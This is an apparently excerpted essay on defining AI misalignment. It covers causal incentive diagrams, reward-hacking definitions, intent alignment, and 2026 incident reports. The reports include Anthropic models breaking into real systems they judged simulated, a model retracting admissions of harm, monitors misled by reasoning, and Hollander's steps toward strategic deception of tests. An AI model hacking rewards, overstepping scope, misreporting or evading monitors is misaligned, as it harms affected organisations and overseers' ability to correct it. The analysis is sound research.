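Unit tests show what a particular learner does. To find out which incentives could be present at all, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, draw a causal influence diagram. Arrows run from the system's decision, through the things it affects, to the reward. Both of the harms that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues imagined for driverless taxis fit on one diagram:

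```
how the taxis drive ---> passengers on board ---> delays and jolts ---> reward
        |
        +-----------> drivers lose their jobs ---> unrest
```

Everitt and colleagues prove that a system can have an incentive to control something only if that thing lies on a path from the decision to the reward. "Passengers on board" lies on such a path, so the taxis could increase their reward by emptying the cars. Unrest does not, so causing it would not increase their reward. The criterion therefore separates the locked-out passengers from the unrest, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted, without considering how the cars learned or requiring anybody to leave unemployment out of a simulator.

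The formal definition compares two expected scores. Let U be the total reward and X the thing in question. Suppose the system follows its best policy, except that X takes the value it would have had under some other decision d. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every best policy π*,

E_π*[U_{X_d}] ≠ E_π*[U],

where both expectations are conditional on what the system has observed. In the taxi example, X is the number of passengers. If changing only that number would change the score, the taxis have an incentive to control it.

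The inequality covers changes in either direction, so a definition of misalignment based on this test must add that the harm raises the score. Suppose protesters block the roads. The diagram then needs an arrow from unrest to delays, which puts unrest on a path to the reward. But blocked roads lower the taxis' score, so the incentive is to prevent unrest. Without the added condition, almost everything that matters to people could fail the test, since a large enough diagram would probably connect it to the reward.

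Everitt and colleagues also acknowledge that a diagram does not show how strong an incentive is, and that whoever draws it must already know what causes what. A path means only that an incentive is possible, but a missing path is more informative because it rules the incentive out whatever the numbers are.

This suggests a way to repair a system. On the news site, posts affect readers' opinions, which affect what they click. Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the software for the clicks predicted by a separate model of each reader's original preferences. The software would then gain nothing by changing a reader's opinions, but would still gain by recommending articles the reader likes. The repair fails if the model's predictions already include the influence of earlier posts.

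### Scoring as if nobody had moved

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) turns this kind of repair into a general training method. The method protects "delicate" parts of the world, which are hard to write a reward for and easy to harm through deliberate manipulation. A person's political beliefs are an example. Designers may be unable to say which beliefs the system should encourage, but still want it to have no incentive to change them.

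The method scores each action as if the delicate part had developed the way it would have under some default behaviour. In the simplest example, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path. The agent can push the person into the river without lowering its score.

A standard agent barges, takes the short path and earns 10 points. The modified training scores the short path as if the person were still standing there, so barging gains nothing and the agent goes the long way for 1 point. If the designers had been able to write down a penalty of 11 for barging, the standard agent would have scored −1 and the modified agent 1.

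The modified agent has no incentive to keep the person dry either. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short path. Krueger and colleagues likewise distinguish having no incentive to change people's preferences from having an incentive to preserve them. They often prefer the former because people should be free to change their minds when they hear a good argument.

Somebody still has to decide which parts of the world are delicate, which Farquhar and colleagues call a complicated ethical decision, and choose the default behaviour. Researchers working on side effects had trouble with the same choice of baseline. Beyond a single step, designers cannot learn from experiments alone how much of an effect runs through the delicate part, so they need a simulator or further assumptions.

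### An arson test for intention

The causal test shows what a system could gain from, but not why it acted as it did. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) define intention in *The Reasons that Agents Act* using only an agent's scores and its alternative actions. An agent intended an outcome if some other action would have been at least as good for it, had that action been guaranteed to produce the same outcome.

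In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. Suppose the insurance pays 10 and the garage was worth 4 to Bob, so the fire gains him 6 and doing nothing gains him 0. If the insurer were certain to pay anyway, doing nothing would gain him 10, which is more than the 6 from the fire, so he intended to get the money. If Alice's car were certain to burn anyway, doing nothing would still gain him 0, which is less than 6, so he did not intend to destroy the car.

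In symbols, the agent follows a policy π and intends a set of outcomes Y if there is an alternative policy π̂ such that

E_π[U] ≤ E_π̂[U, with Y fixed as it would be under π],

and no smaller set of outcomes would do. The last condition keeps Alice's car from counting as intended merely because it appears on the same list as the money. The full definition also covers outcomes that the agent intends in some circumstances and not in others.

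Ward and colleagues prove that an intended outcome must lie on a path from the decision to the reward, which is also the condition for a control incentive. Their definition therefore makes precise the idea behind the doctrine of double effect, and it too exempts harm that is foreseen but not intended. The exemption looks generous in this case, because Bob knew the car would burn. Some legal standards also count almost certain side effects, as "indirect intent", but Ward and colleagues leave these out. Under their definition, a company that is sure its taxis will put drivers out of work does not intend that outcome either.

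Nobody can find a scoring rule by inspecting a language model, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural test of intention. If a system acts differently once an outcome is guaranteed, the test counts it as having intended to bring about that outcome. When a user who feared a heart attack asked GPT-4 about chewing aspirin, it told the user to call an ambulance and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was coming, it recommended the aspirin. By this test, GPT-4 had intended to get the user an ambulance.

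The same test can give a misleading result, because changing a prompt to hold one outcome fixed can change other things as well. GPT-4 translated instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken at face value, this implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. More likely, the added sentence triggered a refusal by making the subject of the text obvious.

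### A definition that almost every proxy fails

Each test so far applies to a single harm. Other researchers have tried to define when a whole reward function is dangerous to optimise. Their attempts were too broad at first, and they partly fixed this.

A designer who cannot write down what people want uses a proxy goal, a measurable stand-in. Reward hacking happens when a system scores well on the proxy and badly on the true goal. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

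J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′),

where J is a policy's expected total score. In other words, some change of policy would raise the proxy score and lower the true one.

In the paper's example, the owner of a cleaning robot values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1 point each, but the proxy rewards only the attic. The proxy is hackable because cleaning only the attic scores 1 on the proxy and 1 in truth, while cleaning the other two rooms scores 0 on the proxy and 2 in truth. If the proxy also rewarded the bedroom with 1 point, the proxy and true scores would never rank two choices of rooms in opposite orders, provided that the robot either definitely cleans a room or definitely doesn't.

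That proviso matters because the better proxy is also hackable if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy always cleans only the kitchen, which gives a proxy score of 0 and a true score of 1. Another cleans only the attic, and only half the time, which scores 0.5 on both. Switching from the first policy to the second raises the proxy score and lowers the true one.

Skalse and colleagues prove that almost all proxies are hackable when every stochastic policy, meaning any policy that may choose at random, is allowed. A proxy is then unhackable only if the proxy or the true reward gives every policy the same score, or if both rank all policies in the same order.

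The proof is easiest to follow for a robot that can pick a policy at random at the start and stick to it. Suppose the proxy is unhackable and neither score is constant. Then one policy is best on both scores and another is worst on both. Let the robot follow the best policy with probability λ and the worst otherwise. As λ rises from 0 to 1, both expected scores rise steadily from lowest to highest. Any other policy therefore has the same true score as one of these mixtures and the same proxy score as one of them. If those two mixtures differ, a mixture halfway between them scores higher than the policy on one measure and lower on the other, which contradicts the assumption that the proxy is unhackable. The two mixtures must therefore always be the same, so the two scores rank all policies alike.

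Considering only policies with a nearly perfect proxy score does not help, because the same result holds for any nonzero margin from perfect. But if the list of policies is finite and at least two of them behave differently, there is always an unhackable proxy that is not constant and does not rank the policies exactly as the true goal does.

Like the broad definition of alignment failure, this definition of hackability applies to nearly everything. An inspector who learns that a proxy is hackable learns little more than that somebody simplified the true goal. Skalse and colleagues call the definition "arguably too strict". It gives equal weight to low proxy scores for good behaviour and high proxy scores for bad behaviour, although the first is often harmless. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes may never discover how to solve climate change, but this is no cause for concern. They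 also note that a proxy can be hackable without any hacking taking place.

They still conclude that reward functions learned from data are almost certainly hackable and that nobody can safely optimise them without further checks. Later experience gives this some support. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* finds — no

 surprise, given the theorem — that flattery, padded answers and other kinds of reward hacking persist even in state-of-the-art models. This 2026 paper argues that developers have mostly patched such behaviours one at a time, and that their persistence points to a structural cause.

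### Counting only proxies that used to work

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) narrows the definition by starting from how designers choose proxies. A designer picks a measure that tracks the true goal under the ordinary behaviour they have in mind. For traffic, the measure might be average speed, because human drivers usually get home sooner when traffic moves faster.

They call the ordinary behaviour the base policy. A proxy R̃ counts as reasonable only if it correlates with the true reward R in the situations that the base policy leads to:

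r = E_base[ (R̃ − J_base(R̃))/σ_R̃ × (R − J_base(R))/σ_R ] > 0.

Here J_base is a reward's average under the base policy, and σ is its standard deviation. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy gets a lower true reward than the base policy:

J(π, R) < J(π_base, R).

Under these two conditions, rewarding the exact opposite of what people want would have terrible results but would not count as hacking, because the reward was never a reasonable proxy. A mediocre policy does not count either, as long as it does no worse than ordinary behaviour.

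Laidlaw and colleagues tested the definition on five simulated tasks. In the traffic task, a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. Optimising average speed led the self-driving cars to block the motorway's on-ramps, so motorway traffic flowed freely while the cars on the ramps never reached their destinations. In all five tasks, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, and optimising the proxy alone reduced the true reward to well below the base policy's. The table gives median true rewards, where higher is better.

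| Task | Fault in the proxy | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Rewards speed instead of short journeys | −2,280 | −57,380 | −1,150 |
| Pandemic restrictions | Omits political cost | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 |
| Insulin dosing | Puts the cost of insulin before health | −72,600 | −599,000 | −47,600 |
| Chatbot answers | Uses a less robust model of human preferences | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 |
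| Watering tomatoes | Also rewards standing in a sprinkler | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 |

The last column shows what happened when training also penalised a policy for reaching situations that are rare under the base policy. The penalty follows from a theorem, which guarantees that

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)].

Both gains are measured from the base policy in standard deviations, and χ² measures how far the new policy's situations and actions differ from the base policy's. Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and the proxy gain is 1. If χ² is 1, the true reward must rise by at least 0.5. If χ² is 4, the lower bound is −0.25, so the true reward might fall.

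Later papers have built on the definition. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses it to prove that a repaired reward function is not hackable, which would have been nearly impossible under the stricter definition. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains policies against all proxies that correlate well enough with the true reward, instead of just one.

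The definition still requires someone to know the true reward. The simulators supply one, but the chatbot task used a larger model of human preferences instead. Laidlaw and colleagues found that a system could hack that model too. The result also depends on the base policy, the ordinary behaviour with which a system is compared. If that behaviour is bad enough, a harmful system can earn a higher true reward and not be classed as a failure.

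More importantly for the taxis, the definition compares outcomes regardless of how they came about. Suppose the true reward penalises unrest, and the fleet's reward correlates with the true reward under human driving. If the unrest is bad enough to outweigh the benefits of the taxis, the fleet is reward hacking by this definition, even though unrest never raised its score. The causal diagram led to the opposite conclusion.

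### Incomplete without being defective

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, published in October, address the same problem without correlations. They argue that an incomplete specification is not unsafe merely because it is incomplete. Let G_S(π) be a policy's score on the specified goal, and let Π_H be the policies that are acceptable under stated human and safety criteria. The specification may be defective if

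arg max G_S ⊄ Π_H,

which means that at least one of the top-scoring policies is unacceptable. A specification can therefore leave out a great deal and still pass, provided that every policy with the top score behaves acceptably.

This has the same form as Definition 3 with ε = 0, which also required every best policy to be acceptable. It improves on Definition 3 because the assessor has to state the criteria for acceptable behaviour. The unrest can make the taxis' specification defective if those criteria cover every consequence for society, but not if they cover collisions and stranded passengers and leave out unemployment.

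The words "at least one" make the test broader than it looks. Suppose the taxis' reward doesn't mention noise. A policy that drives perfectly but sounds the horn outside bedrooms at night gets the same top score as one that drives quietly, so the specification is defective. Omitting almost any harm makes a specification defective if the system can cause that harm without lowering its score. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that scoring outcomes equally can create a defect, and add that tie-breaking rules or other safeguards may stop the system from choosing the bad policy. A narrower test would call a specification defective only if every top-scoring policy were unacceptable. The cauldron robot's specification would still fail this test, because pouring without end scores higher than stopping, but the taxis' specification would no longer fail just because it omits noise.

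They also work out when a small error in the specification stays small. Let G_H(π) be the score that people would give a policy, and suppose that G_S and G_H never differ by more than k for any policy. If π_S is best on the specified goal and π_H is best for people, then

G_H(π_H) ≤ G_S(π_H) + k ≤ G_S(π_S) + k ≤ G_H(π_S) + 2k.

The policy the system should choose is thus at most 2k worse than the best one. With k at 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, people lose at most 0.1. But the limit has to hold for every policy, including those nobody would try until optimisation found them. Average speed, for example, was a good measure until the cars parked on the on-ramps. Laidlaw and colleagues report that in many realistic cases, the proxy and the true reward differ by arbitrarily large amounts in some situations.

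### Harm that nothing rewards

"Pursuing the goal harder pushes the system towards the harm" can mean two things. The harm may itself raise the score, as empty cars did for the taxis, or it may only accompany whatever raises the score. For example, tuning a petrol engine for more power may make it burn more fuel and emit more carbon dioxide, although the carbon dioxide adds nothing to the power. The causal tests count only harm that raises the score, so they exempt the engine. The comparisons by Skalse, Laidlaw and Sienicki and their colleagues can count both kinds of harm, so whether they exempt the engine depends on what the true goal or the criteria include.

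Exempting harm that merely accompanies success leaves some harm uncounted, which Farquhar and colleagues measured on Krueger's simulated news site. They treated readers' interests as delicate and removed the incentive to change them. Interests still drifted, though less than under standard training, and there was no meaningful loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some drift, because readers in the simulation become more interested in whatever they see. An accurate recommender shows people the same topics repeatedly, so it changes their interests more than a random one does. Context swapping reduced the drift at first by slowing learning, but later improved accuracy and so led to more drift.

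Removing an incentive is therefore enough only if the harm is unlikely to happen by accident. Farquhar and colleagues call such systems stable, and compare them to a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure but not when handled carelessly. Political beliefs might be stable, since people already hear arguments from many sides. But if the articles that most interest a reader also happen to radicalise them, a recommender with no incentive to radicalise anyone will still do it. Farquhar and colleagues say that an example can prove a system unstable, but that proving stability seems hard.

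The criterion also misses harm from a goal that the system learned by mistake. The language models that talked about killing people after training on insecure code had been rewarded only for reproducing the code. In a simpler case, researchers rewarded an agent in the video game CoinRun for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they later put the coin directly in front of the agent, it ignored the coin and ran to the end. By Ward and colleagues' behavioural test, the agent had never intended to get the coin.

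Pursuing the specified goal harder would have led the agent to the coin, so its behaviour is not misalignment under this criterion. Agents trained with coins in many different places did pursue the coin. Both kinds of agent had the same reward, so a test of which behaviour that reward encourages cannot distinguish them.

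## Counting only what the system was trying to do

The CoinRun agent that collected the coin and the one that ignored it had the same reward, but they were trying to do different things. A definition of misalignment can use this difference by counting a harm only if it comes from what the system was trying to do. Combustion engines then fall outside the definition, since they aren't trying to do anything.

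### The assistant who buys apples

The best-known definition of this kind comes from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018) defines an AI as aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. Christiano later called this property "intent alignment" in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021).

Christiano compares an aligned AI to a human assistant who tries as hard as possible to do what an employer wants. The assistant may misunderstand an instruction, overlook a side effect, or see the side effect and not realise that the employer would mind. Correcting these faults of knowledge or ability makes the assistant better but not more aligned. Even an assistant who tries to build an aligned AI and accidentally builds a misaligned one counts as aligned.

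Suppose the assistant thinks the employer likes apples and goes to buy some, but the employer prefers oranges. "Trying to do what the employer wants" can mean trying to do the particular thing the employer wants, which is to buy oranges, and the assistant isn't doing that. The phrase can also mean aiming to do whatever the employer wants, which the assistant is doing despite guessing wrongly what that is. Philosophers call the first reading *de re* and the second *de dicto*. Christiano intends the second, so buying the apples is aligned behaviour.

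An aligned assistant also tries to do what the employer wants about asking questions. According to Christiano, that depends on how important the decision is, how confident the assistant is, and how annoying the question would be. Christiano gives no formula, but a simple version is easy to write. If the assistant's guess is wrong with probability q, a wrong guess costs the employer L, and asking costs c, the assistant should ask when

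qL > c.

With a 5% chance of being wrong, asking is worthwhile if the mistake would cost more than 20 times as much as the question.

Under intent alignment, the taxis that put drivers out of work are aligned, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted, because the fleet does what the company wants, whatever happens to the drivers. The taxis that locked out their passengers are harder to classify. Christiano notes that it may make no sense to ask whether very limited systems are aligned, for instance if they cannot recognise or communicate with the person concerned. If those taxis have no notion of the company or its wishes, they are neither aligned nor misaligned, although they are the 2020 paper's clearest example of misalignment.

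Christiano calls the definition "extremely imprecise". It is unclear how to apply a word like "motive" to an AI system, and we apparently can't assume that a system is trying to do whatever its training rewarded. Evolution selected humans for having many descendants, but few people organise their lives around that. Ward and colleagues' causal definition of intention is more exact, but it needs a scoring rule that nobody can extract from a language model. Christiano considers "what the person wants" even more troublesome than "trying", and regards clarifying it as part of the alignment problem.

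### How large a mistake can be

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, asked Christiano how wrong a system can be and still count as trying to do what its user wants. Dai imagined an AI that uses a fixed procedure to work out what its user wants. The procedure usually succeeds but misses the user's objection to "mindcrime", the mistreatment of minds that exist only as computer simulations. Christiano replied that this AI is aligned but has made a moral error. Dai thought some errors must be too severe for an AI to still count as trying, but did not know which ones.

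Dai then suggested calling an AI X% aligned if, given unlimited computing power, it would achieve X% of the greatest value physically possible. Christiano objected that this describes a situation that will never arise. With unlimited computing power, an AI's imperfect understanding of what people want would stop mattering, but in practice it matters a great deal.

Christiano also rejected a definition that calls an AI aligned if running it leads to good long-term results. Under that definition, research in fundamental physics would be alignment research if it helped an AI avoid a physics disaster. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues make the same complaint about the broad definition.

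Christiano considers only the source of a mistake when judging whether an AI is aligned. He accepts the uncomfortable consequence that an AI could kill everyone by mistake while trying to do what people want and still have been aligned. An AI that secretly plots to kill everyone is misaligned under his definition, because it hides the plan knowing that people don't want it. Another participant in the discussion thought the size of the mistake should matter. Since developers cannot foresee every way a system may fail, this participant argued that an aligned system should fail gracefully and that a moral error by its developers should not automatically end in catastrophe.

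Neither Christiano nor Dai found a threshold, and Christiano suspected there may be no sharp line between success and failure. Dai warned that the vagueness could lead to serious policy errors. If a researcher says a method achieves "alignment" and means only that the system will try, a reader using the broad definition will think the method solves far more than it does.

Adding a second term, "safe", reduces this danger. Usman Anwar and colleagues, in a 2024 survey of open problems with language models, call a system aligned if it is trying to behave as some person intends, and safe if it is unlikely to contribute to unplanned, undesirable harm. An AI that kills people by mistake while trying to do what someone intends is aligned but unsafe. A regulator who used both terms could ban this AI as unsafe without proving anything about its aims.

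### A 14-mile traffic jam

An imaginary incident report from the makers of a navigation app illustrates these distinctions. The company has just made four changes. The app now gives slightly more weight to routes with fewer turns, takes account of collisions that people report on social media or in the app, steers drivers away from expected congestion more aggressively, and shows fewer alternative routes to keep the screen uncluttered. Tests on past and simulated traffic looked good, and most users liked the changes individually.

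On 14 January, seven collisions happen within half an hour on an icy road out of a ski resort. Over two hours, the app diverts 5,000 vehicles onto a county road that is about 19 miles shorter than the next best route but gets little maintenance in winter, causing a 14-mile traffic jam. Many cars break down, and hundreds of people spend the night stranded in the snow.

The company had taken precautions against overloading a road. The county road can carry 400 vehicles an hour, and the software checked that the traffic diverted around a collision stayed within that limit. But it assigned each diverted car to a single collision, and it spread the cars almost evenly over the seven. Each collision could therefore send 400 cars an hour down the same road:

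7 × 400 = 2,800 cars an hour.

That makes 5,600 cars in two hours, close to the reported 5,000, on a road with room for 800. The county road had no mobile reception, so the app could not detect the jam and kept sending cars.

The app was misaligned by the broad definition, since people wanted to get home and didn't. Intent alignment barely applies to such simple software, but as far as the app was trying to do anything, it was trying to get drivers round the collisions without overloading a road, which is what the company wanted. The software was buggy, because it enforced a limit for each collision when the road needed one limit for all of them together. The company had also tested it badly, with no measure of the total extra traffic from all diversions and apparently no test with several collisions on one stretch of road. "Buggy" and "badly tested" are more useful descriptions than "misaligned"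 because the company can see from them what to change.

Suppose instead that the app had learned by trial and error to favour roads without reception, because jams there never lowered its score. The same 5,000 cars would be stuck in the snow. Counting cars by road would fix this jam, but with further training the app could learn to favour other places where delays go unrecorded. The word "misaligned" would fit this app much better than the first, although readers could not distinguish the two from a report that described only the traffic.

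### Six steps from a bug to a deception

Yoav Hollander, who helped invent the standard method for testing chip designs, argues that bugs and misalignment overlap but are not the same. In Foretellix's *When is misalignment just a bug?* (2026), Hollander describes six ways a future medical AI might go wrong.

| Step | What the medical AI does |
|---|---|
| 1. Misspecified reward | Marks borderline symptoms as resolved, because this raises its reward and nobody said it was wrong |
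| 2. Wrong goal learned | Takes care when a doctor is watching and cuts corners otherwise, because the severe cases in training were the ones with a doctor present |
| 3. Motivated reasoning | Prescribes a needlessly expensive treatment that the reward favours, and sincerely gives medical reasons |
| 4. Knowing violation | Cuts corners for the reward, although it knows its rules forbid this |
| 5. Partial hiding | Cuts corners and hides it where it expects a check |
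| 6. Strategic deception | Pursues a hidden aim across many tasks and adapts to the tests themselves |

Hollander counts all six steps as misalignment and the first five as bug-like too. The boundary depends on whether testing works. At step 2, testers can try severe cases without a doctor present, a combination that was rare in training. At step 5, they can try many unusual situations where the system had no reason to hide anything. At step 6 this stops working, because the system changes its behaviour in response to the testing, or even corrupts the test equipment. So when testers stop finding new faults, the remaining risk may be low, the tests may be missing something, or the system may be controlling what the testers see.

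Some bugs are not misalignment. If the medical AI misses a rare disease that was absent from its training, Hollander calls this a failure of capability. The navigation app is a similar case, since its makers wanted the right thing but built it wrongly. But Hollander also defines an aligned system as one that "reliably does what its principals actually intend", and a system that misses a disease does not meet that definition. To avoid counting the missed disease as misalignment, the definition needs something like Christiano's distinction between trying to do what the principals intend and succeeding.

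Step 3 is a difficult case for intent alignment because the system is sincere in what it says about the expensive treatment, but the reward has biased how it weighs the evidence. Hollander doubts that there is any fact about what such a system "knew".

### What the 2026 incident reports counted

METR's working definition is the closest to Christiano's. Its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* collects 44 cases in which AI agents took steps "clearly against the user's intention". METR scores each case for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope, and for deception, meaning the steps it took to avoid detection. Twenty-five cases involved both, and in five the agent did things that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence. The navigation app would get no score for overreach, whatever happened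 on the county road, because it did not knowingly go beyond its intended scope.

OpenAI uses "misalignment" more broadly than Christiano does. *Misalignment monitoring*, its guide for software developers, describes a check on whether an agent properly interprets the user's instructions when it handles sensitive data or makes destructive changes. An agent could fail that check by misreading instructions it was trying to follow, which Christiano would call a mistake. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which OpenAI published on 16 September 2026, came with six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour. Whether behaviour is unexpected depends on the people watching, and an agent that is doing its best can still surprise them.

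A category this loose has a practical use, because a company that reports misalignment separately can disclose a case before anyone has shown that it did damage. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* explains that the European code of practice OpenAI signed sets reporting deadlines only for security breaches and serious harm. The incident, in which OpenAI's agents filled a German wiki, did not fit cleanly into either category.

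Whether the break-in at Hugging Face counts as an alignment failure depends heavily on evidence about the agents' reasoning. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, said that the model was doing what it was asked, which would put the fault in the instructions. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent a total of six days at OpenAI examining how the agents had reasoned and worked together. One agent had written that the attack was outside the intended scope, so the case easily meets METR's definition. But a definition that relied on such admissions would miss an agent that did the same thing and wrote down an excuse.

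### Real systems mistaken for a simulation

Anthropic tests its models' ability to attack computer systems by giving them a fictional target and a hidden piece of information to find. In four of these exercises, Anthropic told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. The models broke into real organisations' systems.

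Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) covered the three cases known at the time. Anthropic judged them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where the harness is the software that runs the test. The models had attacked what they believed was part of the exercise, and Anthropic thought this belief was arguably reasonable. This judgement applies Christiano's distinction to real incidents, attributing the harm to the models' mistake about the facts.

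On 9 September, Anthropic withdrew that judgement and found two kinds of misalignment. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interpreted evidence selectively to justify what it was doing. The other was recklessness, in which a model kept trying to finish its task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic also regretted making strong claims about what its models believed based on their stated beliefs.

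Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional one. An internal research model tested whether its surroundings were real, wrongly concluded that it was in a copy of the entire internet, and stopped when it discovered that it was on the real one. It may have stopped only by luck, since it continued the attack in most reruns. Claude Mythos 5, which worried Anthropic most, published harmful software where outsiders could install it and continued to describe its surroundings as simulated.

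Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the outputs that the model had received during the incident, one at a time. The copies judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly said the system was real at about 1% of its steps.

Correcting a false belief should change an action if the belief caused it and wasn't just an excuse. In a further experiment, Anthropic returned to the moment just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan and added evidence that the internet was real. The share of reruns in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it acted outside its test environment about 45% of the time with or without the evidence. Only an explicit statement that the system was live on the public internet made it drop the original plan, and in 22% of those reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Opus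 4.7 attacked significantly less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, so its behaviour looks more like a mistake than Mythos 5's does.

Even a sincere belief that the target was not real might not have excused going ahead. When Anthropic paused one run and asked Mythos 5 how likely it was that its target was real, it answered 5%. Under the rule for asking questions, going ahead would then make sense only if a break-in at a real company were less than 20 times as bad as interrupting a test. When Anthropic challenged the model, it lowered its estimate to between 1% and 2% or less. At 1%, the break-in would still have to be less than 100 times as bad. The model's next step was only to register an account, and it said it would stop if it met a genuine-looking identity check. But an assistant that cared what Anthropic wanted would surely have asked before going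 much further.

The simulator-based definition of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues would not have counted any of this. Suppose Mythos 5 had trained only on fixed data and in simulators. Anthropic found that in about 0.025% of its training episodes, the model excused reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated. Even if every such episode counted as a catastrophe, the model would pass at a tolerance of 1%, and a reviewer who watched 300 random runs would have a 93% chance of seeing none. A reviewer who did see one might approve it, because the websites in training were fake.

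Under the definition, the break-ins would then count as a butterfly effect or malicious use, although the harm was direct and nobody had asked for an attack on a real company. If some of the training had used the live internet, the model would count as unsafe whether or not it had ever broken into anything.

### Deciding afterwards what people wanted

Anthropic gave two verdicts on the same events within six weeks, which raises the suspicion that people can make "misalignment" mean whatever the latest discussion requires. Großmann sees this danger in "unintended", which anyone can stretch after the event to cover almost any harm. If the term is stretched that far, nothing could count as evidence that a harmful system had been aligned.

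Großmann proposes fixing the target in advance and judging the system against it. Anthropic's July verdict shows why this is needed, because none of the four prompts had stated which systems were in scope. An assessor could read them as "find the information by any means" or as "attack only the fictional company". In a later experiment, Anthropic added a message limiting the scope to the systems named in the task. Mythos 5 stopped at once in 90% of reruns when this message was the most recent input, but in only 40% when it had taken three more turns since. Without the message, it never stopped. The runs that continued after the message broke a written rule, so an assessor does not have to guess what Anthropic wanted.

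The objection does little to weaken Anthropic's second verdict. The harm was the same in September as in July, but the evidence about how the models reasoned had changed. The verdict depends on an unwritten aim, that a model should not break into strangers' systems, though Anthropic can hardly have invented that aim afterwards.

Specifying the target in advance is harder when a system's job is less definite. Großmann points out that the target could be people's instructions, intentions, preferences, interests or values, and that improving alignment with one can worsen alignment with another. Facts that nobody knows yet may also matter. Suppose an AI helps a drug company improve the way two proteins bind, and a new disease later turns out to depend on a very similar interaction. The same help could now be dangerous. The AI was aligned with the target specified in advance, which seems right,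 but that target did not protect against the danger.

Targets also change, and AI systems may help change them. If people who talk to AI agents every day gradually accept agents that act on their own, an agent could pass next year's assessment because it helped change the standard. Großmann therefore thinks a fixed target works best for narrow tasks, such as keeping an agent to a list of approved actions. A narrow target is easy to test, but it covers less. "Carry passengers safely and on time" is a clear target for a taxi fleet, but the fleet that causes unrest would still meet it.

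### Finding out what a model was trying to do

A fixed target records what people wanted, but assessors still need to know what the system was trying to do, because the answer affects what a company does next. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* gives the example of a model that deletes the code monitoring it. If the model was confused, perhaps while trying to make a program faster, a simple filter that holds destructive actions for a user's approval should be enough. If the model meant to escape monitoring, it would find a way round the filter, and the company would need stronger and more expensive protection. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the "motives" behind the most serious ones.

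The most direct evidence is what a model writes while it works and how it answers questions afterwards. Anthropic trusts this evidence most because researchers have the most experience with it, but it is useful only if the model knows why it acted and reports its reasons honestly. Mythos 5's answers varied with the circumstances: it acknowledged possible harm 13% of the time when asked ordinary follow-up questions and 27% when Anthropic described the answer as a private note. When it admitted some chance of harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in only 7%.

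Researchers can also look inside the model. One of Anthropic's tools translates the model's internal activity into plain-language paragraphs, but these sometimes contain fabrications. The results gave only weak evidence that Mythos 5's writing was more confident than its internal state. Researchers can also edit the evidence and rerun the model, which avoids relying on the model's own account, but a rerun that starts in the middle of an attack may just continue it. Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

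Automated monitors have the same problem. OpenAI warns that a flag from its misalignment monitor does not establish that an agent acted against its instructions. Anthropic ran one of its AI monitors on the record of the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half. The reasoning had the opposite effect in the internal research model's attack, which the monitor would probably have missed if the model had not identified the harm in writing.

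## Counting only harm the machine is responsible for

After a car crash, a court can often decide who was responsible by asking whether each driver took reasonable care, without finding out what either was trying to do. A definition of alignment failure could likewise count only the harm for which the machine is responsible. Such a rule already exists for self-driving cars. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), three years before they criticised the broad definition in their paper on alignment. The rule is a mathematical safety standard called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which they developed at Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems.

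### Staying in the parking lot

The 2017 paper first considers the strictest possible standard, under which an action is absolutely safe if no accident can ever follow it. Suppose a car is in the middle lane of a motorway, with other cars on all sides. Any of them could swerve into it, and the car can do nothing to rule that out. This situation arises on every motorway with more than two lanes, so forbidding it "amounts to staying in the parking lot".

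Parking would not be enough either, because somebody can drive into a parked car. Absolute safety, like the broad definition with zero tolerance, holds a machine responsible for everything that happens around it.

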